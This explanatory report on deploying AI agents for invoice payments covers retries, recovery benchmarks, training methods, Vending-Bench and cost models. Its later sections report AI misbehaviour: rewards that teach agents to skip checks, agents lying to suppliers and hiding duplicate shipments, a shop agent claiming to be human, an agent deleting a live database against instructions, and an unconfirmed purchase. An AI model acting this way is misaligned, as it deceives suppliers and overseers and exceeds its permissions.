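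*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) addresses this by calculating the key from a few chosen fields. The office could use the supplier and the invoice number, so a change in wording would not change the key. But the service in that design stores a key for only 24 hours by default, so a payment sent on Friday and tried again on Monday would go out twice. Choosing too few fields can also make separate payments look like duplicates. If the office pays for 120 filters now and 80 later on the same invoice, both payments would have the same key. It is safest for the payment software to create one key for each intended payment, save it before the first attempt and use it in place of any key the agent supplies.

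Payment protocols made for agents don't always prevent a retry from being counted as a second charge. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) found a draft protocol in which this can happen when a reply is lost. Another protocol requires a key to identify retries in its web interface, but not in its version for the Model Context Protocol. The specifications allow these faults, but the analysis doesn't report that anyone has lost money through them.

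### Recovery depends on when the fault occurs

In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured recovery separately from ability. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with a fault, and defined the recovery rate as the share of successful normal runs whose faulted counterpart also succeeded. In the main study, with two small Llama models and 12 tasks, agents completed 83.5% of normal runs. Their recovery rate was only 46.7% when the reply to a completed action was lost.

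With simple retries, 53% of the UndoBench runs with a fault produced a duplicate. This is far higher than Li's 0.5% because the software in UndoBench resent the call up to three times after any error, and the models' own judgement mattered much less. Li also found that automatic retries lowered the share of runs with every action done exactly once from 72% to 50%. An office should therefore turn off automatic retries for payments that have no key.

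Recovery depends as much on when the fault occurs as on the method used. The next table shows recovery rates on four tasks for two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault halfway through | Reply lost after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retry | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys, where the service accepts them | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Look first, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

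Any method will do if nothing has changed yet. Keys look weak in the last column because most services in the test ignored them. When Sah and colleagues made all the services in the 12 tasks accept keys, recovery from lost replies rose from 33% to 97%. (They added the look-first method after seeing the main results, so its figures need confirming.)

Faults halfway through a change were the hardest to recover from. Checking the current state first led to recovery in only one of the four tasks, where the agent could see that half the work was done and finish the rest. In another, an interrupted program had left a lock on the files, and the agent had no permitted way to remove it. An invoice booked in the ledger but not against the order would raise the same problem, because the agent would need a tool to repair the booking as well as one to see it.

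Another form of recovery is the checkpoint, where the harness saves the agent's state and returns to it after a fault. This works for drafts and calculations, but restoring the agent doesn't restore the bank's records, and an agent returned to a point before a payment has no record of making it. A compensating action is a new step that offsets an earlier one, such as asking an honest supplier to refund a double payment. It is unlikely to recover money paid to a forger. Sah and colleagues describe both methods but didn't test them, because nobody can take a snapshot of an outside payment service and their tasks had no compensating actions prepared.

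### Notes that outlast the context

An agent can recover more easily if it knows what it has already done, even after a restart or when the early steps no longer fit in its context. MAKER gives the clearest evidence that a record outside the model can help. Each call received the current position instead of the full history, and the error rate per move stayed about the same regardless of how many disks the puzzle had. In the experiments described earlier, where one model kept the whole task in its context, errors became more common as tasks grew longer.

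Disk positions contain everything needed to choose the next move, but it is hard to know in advance what an invoice record must contain. Free-form notes, such as the notepad that Khanal and colleagues tested, have done less well.

Notes about the agent's own actions also can't show whether an action went through when the service's reply is lost. One method in UndoBench kept a journal of every change the agent attempted but couldn't look up what the services had done. It recovered from 43.9% of lost replies, compared with 42.8% for simple retries. For a payment, the journal showed only that the agent had sent it, which the agent already knew.

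Pan and colleagues recommend recording where each item in an agent's memory came from and what authority it has, partly because attackers can plant false entries. For the air filters, the payment software and the agent could keep a record like this:

| Item | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Filters received | 120 of 200 | Goods receipt |
| Bank account | Changed, then confirmed by phone | Supervisor |
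| Payment for 120 filters | Key saved, request sent, no reply yet | Payment software |

An agent can start a new run from this record without the old conversation. It can check the payment's status with the bank using that key and, if the bank has no record of the payment, resend the request with the same key.

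## Training agents for long procedures

Checks and records leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also train it further so that it makes fewer mistakes to begin with. For the invoice office, the obvious training data is its own past work, such as 1,000 invoices that an experienced clerk handled correctly. The model learns to predict the clerk's next action at each point, which is a form of imitation learning.

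### Copying an expert

A good clerk rarely opens the wrong purchase order, so records of the clerk's work contain almost no examples of noticing the mistake and closing the order. An agent trained on these records may copy the clerk almost perfectly until it opens a wrong order itself. Because it has seen few examples of that situation, it is then more likely to make another mistake and stray further from the procedure.

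Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let ε be the probability that the learner acts differently from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert gets into, and let T be the number of steps. If a bad step costs at most 1, the total expected cost J satisfies

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square arises because the learner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability about ε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps.

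With ε = 0.001, the bound allows an average of at most 1.6 extra mistakes in a run of 40 steps and 160 in a run of 400, so it grows a hundredfold when the run gets ten times longer. A run of T steps can't contain more than T mistakes, so the bound is uninformative once T reaches 1/ε, or 1,000 steps. It stops being useful much sooner for an office that wants to know how many runs will be perfect, because even at 40 steps, an average of 1.6 mistakes per run could mean a mistake in every run.

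The chance that the agent makes any mistake is at most Tε, or 4% for 40 steps and 40% for 400, because until its first mistake it is still in situations that the expert gets into. Under strict grading, at most 4% of the office's 40-step invoices would fail, however badly the agent behaved after its first mistake. The T² term describes the damage in those failed runs, where an agent that has already made a mistake may still send a payment.

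### Corrections in the learner's own situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. In the invoice office, the developer would first train an agent on the clerk's records. The agent then processes invoices with payments switched off, and the clerk gives the right action for each situation it reached. The developer adds these answers to the earlier examples, retrains the agent and repeats the process. The examples then include situations where the agent has opened the wrong purchase order, with the right action for each.

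Under certain conditions, this gives

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant.

Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy in the situations the learners reached during training, and u is the most a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. The next table uses ε = 0.001 and leaves out the constant.

| Method | 40 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|
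| Copying | 1.6 | 160 |
| DAgger, u = 1 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| DAgger, u = 5 | 0.2 | 2 |
| DAgger, u = T | 1.6 | 160 |

The constant could be larger than the smallest of these numbers, so the table shows how they grow, not what an office should expect. An error rate of 0.001 is also harder to reach with DAgger, because the agent has to learn what to do in situations that the clerk never gets into. The proof assumes unlimited examples in each round, a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and a strongly convex loss function, which large neural networks generally don't have.

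Whether DAgger helps depends mostly on u, the harm a single mistake does even if an expert takes over right after it. If the agent opens the wrong purchase order, a clerk can close it, so u is small. If the agent pays a forger, even the best clerk may not get the money back, so u can be large. Ross and colleagues note that, in the worst case, u can grow in proportion to T, the number of steps, and DAgger then has no advantage over copying.

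### Teaching robots to recover

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), simulated robots carry out 100 household tasks. The organisers supply 20,000 demonstrations, totalling 1,950 hours, in which people steer the robot. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) found in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* that these demonstrations contain almost no recoveries from mistakes, and that a single failed grasp ended many of their robot's attempts.

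Researchers tried adding examples of recovering from mistakes to a robot's training data. For a task in which the robot sets up a coffee station, they restored failed runs in the simulator, had a person steer the robot out of trouble, and added 70 of these corrections to the data. The robot then met 36.7% of the task's goals on average, compared with 26.7% without the corrections, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.13). On a simpler task, turning on a radio, scripted recoveries raised the success rate from about 50% to 60–75%. Both kinds of correction seemed most useful for undertrained models, because the model trained without them closed most of the gap as its main training continued.

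*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports a much clearer result from a real robot making pour-over coffee. The test measured how often the robot recovered after failing at either of two steps with the paper filter. When the robot simply tried again, it succeeded in 14 of 100 attempts at one step and 8 of 100 at the other. With an added module that uses the history of the run, it succeeded in 94 and 82. The test covered two known failures in one task, so it shows that recovery can be taught, but not that the robot would recover from other kinds of failure.

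### Rewarding the result

In reinforcement learning, the agent tries the task and gets a reward, such as 1 if the right payment went out and 0 otherwise, so no expert has to demonstrate each step. Training then makes the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely. A common method runs the same task several times and compares each run's reward with the group average. If six of eight runs succeed, the average is 0.75, so every action in a successful run gets a credit of +0.25 and every action in a failed run gets −0.75.

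A single reward at the end of a run applies equally to every step. If the agent gets an invoice wrong because it mistyped an amount at step 23 of 40, the other 39 steps get the same penalty. If it misreads a receipt but the invoice still comes out right, the misreading earns credit. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of tracing the reward to the decisions that earned it.

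The errors average out over enough runs, but that can take thousands of runs. Suppose reading the goods receipt twice raises the success rate from 65% to 70%. A developer would need about 1,400 runs with the second reading and 1,400 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting this improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

### Rewarding the steps

Developers can reward useful steps directly, as Trinh and colleagues did for questions that identified a gap, but someone then has to decide in advance which steps are useful. Alternatively, a second model, called a critic, can estimate the chance of success at each point in the run, as in *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026). In the simplest version, a step's credit is the change in that estimate. If opening the wrong purchase order lowers the estimate from 80% to 30%, the step gets a credit of −0.5. The credits for a whole run add up to the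 final result minus the first estimate, so an agent can't increase its total credit by repeating a step.

Estimates of a single step's credit are often unreliable because the result also depends on everything the agent does later. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts how much weight the step's own credit gets. The weight is roughly the share of the variation in results that comes from the action itself. Suppose the agent makes the right choice half the time, and it succeeds 70% of the time after the right choice and never after the wrong one. The choice then accounts for 54% of the variation. The second reading of the receipt accounts for only 0.3%, so the agent would learn about that step almost entirely from the result of the whole run.

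*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also combines credit for the whole run with credit for each step, but sets the balance using the probability the model gave to its own response. It reports the highest average success among the methods it compared on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). AdaStep also reports improvements on both.

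Higher average success doesn't tell an office whether the agent became more consistent, so a developer should also compare pass^k before and after training.

### How a reward for results teaches shortcuts

Suppose the reward depends only on whether the payment was right. Let f be the share of invoices with a forged bank account, δ the chance that checking the account spoils a run that would otherwise succeed, and c any penalty for the time it takes. If the check catches every forgery, an agent that checks earns 1 − δ − c on average (ignoring the few forgeries on which δ makes no difference), and one that never checks earns 1 − f. Skipping the check earns more when

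f < δ + c.

If one invoice in 1,000 is forged and the agent wrongly holds up 1% of genuine ones when it checks, checking causes about ten errors for every forgery it could catch. Training will then push the agent towards skipping the check, even if nobody intends this. The agent would then reach correct answers without doing the prescribed checks, as Schabert and Peters found. A grader would also reward runs like those METR counted as cheating if it failed to detect them.

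Using a critic to assign credit doesn't solve this problem. The check raises the chance of a correct payment from 99.9% to at most 100%, so its credit is at most 0.001.

The inequality also suggests that a developer can discourage skipping the confirmation by including more forged invoices in training. If one in ten is forged, f is 10% and skipping no longer earns the agent more reward. The developer can also count a run as successful only if the payment system's records show that a person confirmed the account. An agent might learn to request the confirmation and ignore the answer, but with enough forged invoices in training, that would also reduce its reward.

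### Robots that practise

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined demonstrations, corrections and a reward for results to train a robot to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method. The robot attempts the task while a person sometimes takes over to correct it, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. The reward is

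- −1 for every step before the end,
- 0 at the end of a successful attempt, and
- a large negative number at the end of a failed one.

A critic learns to predict how many steps remain until success, so its estimate of progress drops when the robot makes a mistake. The software marks each action as positive if it did better than a threshold and negative otherwise, but always marks human corrections as positive. The robot's model then trains on all the data, including the failures, with these marks attached. When the robot performs a task, the software prompts the model for positive actions.

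Because every step carries a penalty, an agent is rewarded for speed and gains by skipping anything the success label omits. It can quickly learn a requirement that the label includes. In one test, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar was centred and facing up. The robot often got this wrong after training on demonstrations, but after two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

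The final model succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at every task except folding varied laundry, which the researchers measured on button-up shirts. Practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on those shirts and on espresso. The time limits were 200 seconds for a double espresso, 500 for a button-up shirt and 600 for a box.

Amin and colleagues also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold laundry for more than two hours in a home that was new to it. A robot can run this long and still fail many times. Thirteen hours has room for 234 attempts of 200 seconds each, and at a 90% success rate about 23 would fail.

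The robot practised fixed tasks, with a separately tuned model for each, and needed a lot of human help. For the boxes, each of two training rounds used 600 unaided attempts and 360 in which a person could step in. People also had to judge the results and reset the scene.

### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR tasks are longer, and the robot has to do them without help. The 2025 contest's tasks took people 6.6 minutes on average and up to about 14, according to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), a report on that year's winning entry. The table gives the share of attempts that met every goal on hidden test cases. The 2025 figure comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025), and the 2026 figures come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), by He, Ye and colleagues, whose system came second.

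| Entry | Tasks | Time allowed | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 2 × human time | 12.4% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 1.5 × human time | 48.2% |
| 2026, second place | 100 | 1.5 × human time | 41.2% |
| 2026, third place | 100 | 1.5 × human time | 39.6% |

The two contests' tasks were not all the same, but progress was large on the ones they shared. On public test cases for the 50 tasks from 2025, He and colleagues reached 38.1% with less time, while the 2025 winner reached 11.2%.

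The team's average success rate was steady at 40.9% over three rounds of tests, with a standard deviation of 1 point. When the team instead took the best result for each test case from all its past evaluations, the rate rose to 79.5%. That figure combines different versions of the system, so it isn't a true pass@k, but it shows that the robot could do many things, though not dependably. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules forbid teams from assembling a submission this way.

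Hidden tests also guard against optimistic self-reports. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports a 45.4% success rate for its complete system on the public cases. An entry with the same name scored 32.0% on the hidden cases, though it may have been a different version.

The teams knew a great deal about the tasks in advance. They had 200 demonstrations of every task in the test, and the system of He and colleagues was told which task it was doing. It had 17 sets of extra model weights for different groups of tasks, four more for the skills of picking, placing, opening and closing, and gripper rules for particular tasks. The group weights alone raised success on the public cases from 21.3% to 26.9%. Choosing the best setup for each task and adding the four skills raised it to 38.1%. The test cases varied the starting conditions, much like giving an invoice agent new invoices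 to process with a procedure it has already practised.

### New procedures and exceptions

If an office changes its procedure, earlier training may no longer help. The BEHAVIOR results can't show whether training helps with new tasks, but Larchenko and colleagues provide some evidence on new layouts of the same task. They had GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, practise household tasks in the simulator and write down what worked, without changing the model's weights. On layouts it had not seen, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded. Earlier practice with a lighter robot and different cameras did not transfer.

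Larchenko and colleagues compared Astra with their trained robot model on 14 tasks. Astra achieved 63.9% of the goals on average, compared with 10.8% for the trained model. They chose those tasks partly because Astra had done better on them, so the gap overstates its advantage. An attempt by Astra also cost tens of dollars and took about 17 times as long as the robot's movements alone.

In a broader test by another team, which He and colleagues cite, Astra used notes prepared from the demonstrations and completed 37% of all 100 tasks. With one attempt per task, the margin of error is almost 10 points either way, so this is close to what He and colleagues' specially trained system achieved. For a procedure that changes often, good notes may therefore be a better choice than training, since someone can edit a note in minutes. But the notes were also task-specific, as were the prompts in *RoboHarness*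 (2026), which a person wrote for each task.

*When Robots Do the Chores* (Zhu, Guo et al., 2026) tested planning for household tasks described in free-form instructions. The top models met only 59% of the goals and completed 16% of the tasks. The experiments used GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, so newer models would probably do better.

General habits may transfer more easily than particular steps. Trinh and colleagues' training in asking questions, for example, carried over from databases to code repair. An agent can use the habit of noticing missing information in any procedure, but a learned detail such as a 2% limit is useful only until the office changes it.

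Exceptions are harder to train for because they are rare. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, a set of 1,000 past invoices contains about one example. Another option is to call in a stronger model when something goes wrong, but Larchenko and colleagues found no gain they could attribute to this when Astra took over only for short recoveries. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, control then returned to a robot model that still couldn't do the step that required precision.

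An office can use its own procedure to test whether training carries over to new cases. It can raise the limit on small differences from 2% to 3% in the written rules, then give the agent invoices with a 2.5% difference before and after training. If the agent accepted them before but rejects them after, training has taught it to apply the old limit instead of following the written procedure. The developer can also leave one kind of exception, such as partial deliveries, out of the training data and check whether the trained agent handles a delivery of 120 filters from an order of 200 better than it did before.

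## Deciding whether to hand a procedure to an agent

Testing an agent on hundreds of single invoices may not show how it would do over a year, when a mistake in March can affect every later month. The longest records of agents doing such work come from small shops, some simulated and some real.

### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has a language model run a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find wholesalers, order by email, set prices, and tell a helper agent when to restock the machine and collect the cash. Each of these jobs is easy, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The model can keep notes, but at any point it sees only the latest 30,000 tokens.

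Each model did the task five times, and one person did it once, for five hours. The table gives the value of the cash and stock at the end.

| | Average | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Person | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

On average Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than twice as much as the person, but in at least one run it sold nothing.

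Failed runs usually went wrong when the agent assumed that goods had arrived by the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email. It told its helper to restock the machine, which failed because the delivery came later that day. Checking again in the evening would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude instead declared the business closed, treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. In another, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary text for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran.

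The false belief about a delivery fits the records of these failures better than a full context does. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its context filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the date the context filled up and the date sales stopped was only 0.17, though nine averages can't establish much. The false belief also resembles the early errors that researchers found when they traced failed runs in other kinds of work.

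### A simulated year

All those models are now old. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* extends the run to a year and scores only the final bank balance. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. In the latest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads with an average balance of $15,515. The table compares three newer models with their predecessors.

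| New model | Average balance | Predecessor | Average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |

The best models now work steadily throughout the simulated year, so the collapses of 2025 no longer seem to be their main problem. But they still earn much less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, four times Astra's result. Nobody seems to have tested that strategy in the simulation, so the estimate is less reliable than the scores.

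An agent can also reach a good balance through bad conduct. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer test with vending machines, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds. Andon Labs therefore read the records behind its scores. Claude Opus 5.5 once reduced the prices it had actually paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its old supplier had charged the lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy in its notes to hide duplicate shipments. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up.

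GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying, so the other models' lies weren't necessary. But the instructions told every model that only its bank balance would count, which gave each one a reason to lie whenever lying would raise that balance. An office that judges its agent by how much it saves on each invoice gives the agent the same incentive, and any lies that worked would cost real suppliers money.

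### Project Vend and other real shops

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs moved the experiment into Anthropic's San Francisco office as Project Vend. Anthropic wanted to know whether a model could work for days or weeks without human help. The agent, called Claudius, sold snacks, custom merchandise and engraved tungsten cubes. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that in the first phase Claudius lost money, let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

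The shop did better in a second phase, according to IntuitionLabs. But the model, instructions, tools and division of roles had all changed, so nobody can tell which change helped. An office trying to improve its own agent will learn more by changing one thing at a time.

In a related test in December 2025, Anthropic's red team, whose job is to find weaknesses, and journalists at the Wall Street Journal put one agent in charge of a kiosk in the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business started with $1,000 and that purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish soon ruined it. The second agent evidently didn't provide the control that a human manager would have. Ordinary customers would put less pressure on an agent than people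 trying to find its weaknesses, but a forger would put on more.

Other shops had similar results. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in. The agents used their tools well and handled small tasks, but they planned poorly and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered credit towards its happy-hour prices, in effect lending money on very bad terms.

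Andon Labs has since given an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate credit card and a real shop in San Francisco with two human employees. The lease costs $7,500 a month for three years, or $270,000 in all. Observer reports no financial results for the shop. Petersson regards the parts that don't work as useful information about how far away full automation is. Unlike a research company, an office that pays suppliers has to get that information without losing money.

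### How often people have to step in

Most companies have given their agents much less independence than Luna had. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build and run agents, found that 68% of the agents in use took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Ten steps are a quarter of the invoice procedure. The figure describes how companies set up their agents in 2025, and some of those agents could probably have completed more steps without intervention.

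In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its own agents had needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The agents succeeded in 35% of tasks of that length. If this rate includes runs in which someone helped, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks by themselves.

Interventions range from a one-line answer to an afternoon of repairs. The working time they take therefore matters more to the office than how many there are, and it should be counted in the cost of the agent.

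### How often failures happen and how much they cost

Rabanser and colleagues mention two incidents from 2025. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database, although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, bought something without the user's confirmation. A benchmark would count each as one failed run, but losing a database can stop a whole business, while a customer may be able to return an unwanted purchase.

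Rabanser and colleagues combine the frequency of violations with their severity in a safety score,

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity).

An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 4% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits severe violations (severity 1) in 1% of tasks. Most offices would much rather have the first agent, so they need to see both the frequency and the severity of violations.

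Suppose an invoice agent makes a €20 filing error on 3.9% of invoices and a €20,000 mistake on 0.1%. The filing errors cost an average of €0.78 per invoice, and the serious mistakes cost €20. The serious mistakes are one in 40 failures but cause 96% of the loss. A test on 300 invoices has a 26% chance of including at least one of them, so a company could easily approve this agent after seeing only its filing errors.

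The possible loss also depends on what the agent has permission to do. If an agent can only pay invoices into accounts that someone has already confirmed, one wrong payment can cost little more than the invoice amount. A single bad command could cost more than a year of wrong payments if the agent can also delete supplier records. Removing that permission reduces the possible loss even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

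### The cost of an invoice

To compare an agent with a clerk, let w be the cost of the work on each invoice, e the share of invoices with an error that nobody notices in time, and L the average loss from such an error. Then

cost per invoice = w + e × L.

Suppose the agent costs €1 per invoice and fails silently on 4%, while a clerk costs €15 and makes errors on 1%. The agent is cheaper if

1 + 0.04L < 15 + 0.01L,

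which means that L must be less than 14/0.03, or about €467. In general, the break-even loss is the saving on labour divided by the difference in error rates.

The agent costs €1 per invoice and gets 4% wrong, while the clerk costs €15 and gets 1% wrong, so the agent saves €14 per invoice before errors are counted. If the average error loses a payment of €2,436, the total cost per invoice is about €98 for the agent and €39 for the clerk. If the average error is a misfiled document that costs €20 to correct, the totals are €1.80 and €15.20. The same agent can therefore be a good choice for filing but a bad one for payments.

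Invoices the agent hands back also cost money. If it hands half of all invoices to a clerk at €15 each, the average cost per invoice rises from €1 to €8.50. If silent failures stay at 4% of all invoices, the break-even loss falls from €467 to €217.

An average can also fail to show whether errors are scattered or repeated. Five clerks will probably make different mistakes, but an agent that misreads "small differences may be accepted" may do so on every invoice with a small difference until someone notices. If there are 40 of these invoices a month and each misreading costs €20, the error costs €2,400 if it lasts three months, but about €200 if a weekly check finds it.

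### How often people make mistakes

The comparison depends as much on the clerk's 1% error rate as on the agent's 4%. If the clerk's rate were also 4%, the agent would be cheaper however large the loss from an error. Companies often know their agents' error rates better than their employees' because they test only the agents.

The best-known estimates of how often people skip items in written procedures come from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983), which Swain and Guttmann wrote for nuclear power plants. The last column of the table assumes that omissions are independent.

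| How the person uses a list of more than ten items | Chance of skipping an item | At least one skipped in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item | 0.3% | 11% |
| Follows the list without ticking items off | 1% | 33% |
| Should use the list but works without it | 5% | 87% |

These estimates rest largely on expert judgement and concern plant operators rather than invoice clerks. Swain and Guttmann say they could be too high or too low by a factor of three or more. Still, the figures suggest that a clerk probably doesn't carry out all 40 steps every time. Ticking off the items seems to help people in much the same way that releasing one step at a time helped the small language model.

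A skipped step doesn't always lead to an incorrect payment. The invoice may have been in order anyway, or a colleague may catch the omission later, so a clerk who skips a step on 11% of invoices could well pay only 1% incorrectly. To compare the clerk and the agent fairly, the office should use the same measure for both, either incorrect payments or skipped steps.

### Adding a reviewer

A reviewer costs money on every invoice but prevents losses only on the wrong ones. If a review costs v and catches a share s of the errors, the cost of an invoice becomes

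w + v + e × (1 − s) × L.

A review is worth its cost, v, when v < e × s × L, where e is the chance of an error, s is the chance that the review catches it, and L is the loss if it goes uncaught. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a person checking routine work misses about 10% of errors with written materials and about 20% without such materials. The table assumes that a review costs €4, a good reviewer catches 90% of errors, and a poor one catches half.

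| Average loss from an error | Clerk | Agent | Agent, good reviewer | Agent, poor reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €15.20 | €1.80 | €5.08 | €5.40 |
| €200 | €17.00 | €9.00 | €5.80 | €9.00 |
| €467 | €19.67 | €19.68 | €6.87 | €14.34 |
| €2,436 | €39.36 | €98.44 | €14.74 | €53.72 |

With the good reviewer, the agent is cheaper than the clerk at any loss, because only 0.4% of invoices still contain an error. The reviewer has to catch more than 75% of the errors for this to hold. With the poor reviewer, the agent is cheaper only up to an average loss of €1,000. (Redoing the invoices that the good reviewer rejects would add about €0.54 per invoice.)

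If the office also has someone review the clerk's work, and review catches 90% of both the clerk's and the agent's errors, the break-even loss rises tenfold, to €4,667. Above that loss, the agent costs more than the clerk even when the work of both is reviewed.

A catch rate of 90% is hard to sustain. The reviewer has to open the goods receipt and the bank record, because agents often report that they followed the rules when they didn't. Four euros buys only a few minutes of a clerk's time, which may not be enough to check both documents. Reviewers may also grow careless after approving a hundred correct invoices in a row. The office can measure the catch rate by adding a few invoices with known errors to the queue, with safeguards so that nobody pays them.

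Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people around the world in which the most common concern about AI was unreliability, including the burden of checking results.

### Starting now or waiting

Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to distinguish between augmentation, in which an agent helps a person who checks the result, and automation, in which the agent acts alone. They accept lower reliability for augmentation, which is the main argument for starting early. An agent that prepares invoices for a clerk to approve can save work now, even if it isn't reliable enough to pay them without approval. The office also learns where its own procedure is vague and which invoices the agent gets wrong, which it couldn't learn from a published benchmark.

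The total savings depend on how many invoices an office handles. With an average loss of €200 and a good reviewer, the agent saves €11.20 per invoice compared with an unreviewed clerk. If the tests, payment limits and records cost €60,000 to set up, an office with 1,000 invoices a month recovers that in less than six months, while one with 100 needs about four and a half years. The larger office has a good reason to start, but the smaller one would do better to wait for a cheaper product that needs less preparation.

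The case for waiting is strongest where errors are serious and hard to notice. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do best in fields such as programming, where software can check the output and errors show up quickly, and worst in fields such as law, where a qualified person must judge the output. Paying invoices has elements of both. A program can check that a payment matches the order, but it may take weeks for anyone to discover that the money went to a forger.

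Rabanser and colleagues also consider at least 99.9% accuracy necessary for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach it. If they are right, an office that waits for such an agent may wait a very long time. Progress on Vending-Bench is a reason to be less pessimistic. The first version's agents often stopped selling within weeks, while the best current ones run the business for a year, though a growing bank balance isn't evidence that an agent gets 99.9% of its individual decisions right.

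The formula leaves out a drawback of starting early. If the office lets its experienced clerks go, it loses its best reviewers and the people who could take over when the agent fails. It would be better to keep them until the agent has worked through a full year, including the year-end accounts.

A clear limit on small differences, a set of past invoices with verified answers and a guard on changed bank accounts will be just as useful with better models. An office that decides to wait can prepare them in the meantime.

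### From past invoices to live payments

The easiest way to start is to test the agent on invoices the office has already settled. The agent processes them with payments switched off, and the office compares its decisions with the clerks'. The clerks will have made some mistakes, so someone who doesn't know which decision came from the agent should judge the cases where the two decisions differ.

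A random sample contains few exceptions, so the office should test extra ones and weight the results. If partial deliveries make up 5% of invoices and the agent gets 20% of them wrong, compared with 2% of the rest, its overall error rate is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%.

If the clerks handled partial deliveries, the agent's error rate would fall to 2% without any change to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that companies consider requiring a set level of reliability before an agent starts live work, much as aviation requires certification before service. The office should choose that level before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to accept whatever the agent achieves.

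Next, the agent can process new invoices alongside the clerks, still without paying anything. This tests how it handles slow replies, missing documents and suppliers who change their minds, which old files can't test. The clerks should finish each invoice before they see the agent's version, because otherwise they may just agree with it. Even then, the clerks and the agent can reach the same wrong answer if the goods receipt is wrong.

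When the agent starts making payments, limits on irreversible actions keep the loss from any one mistake small. With the figures above, the office might let the agent pay invoices of up to €400 into confirmed accounts, since losing a whole payment would cost less than the break-even €467. A daily limit on total payments also matters, because an agent can repeat a small mistake many times in an hour. The agent prepares larger payments and a clerk releases them. Only people change bank accounts or delete anything.

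The office then has to keep checking a random sample of finished invoices, including those that look normal. If it checks 50 a week against bank statements and delivery notes, and the agent gets 4% wrong, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one error in the first week. For an error that affects one invoice in 1,000, the chance is only 5%, so sampling can't replace the limits on payments. A written rule should set how many errors in the sample send the agent back to preparing drafts. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest reporting incidents the way industries such as aviation do, which would mean recording near misses, such as a wrong payment that a clerk stopped, along with actual losses.

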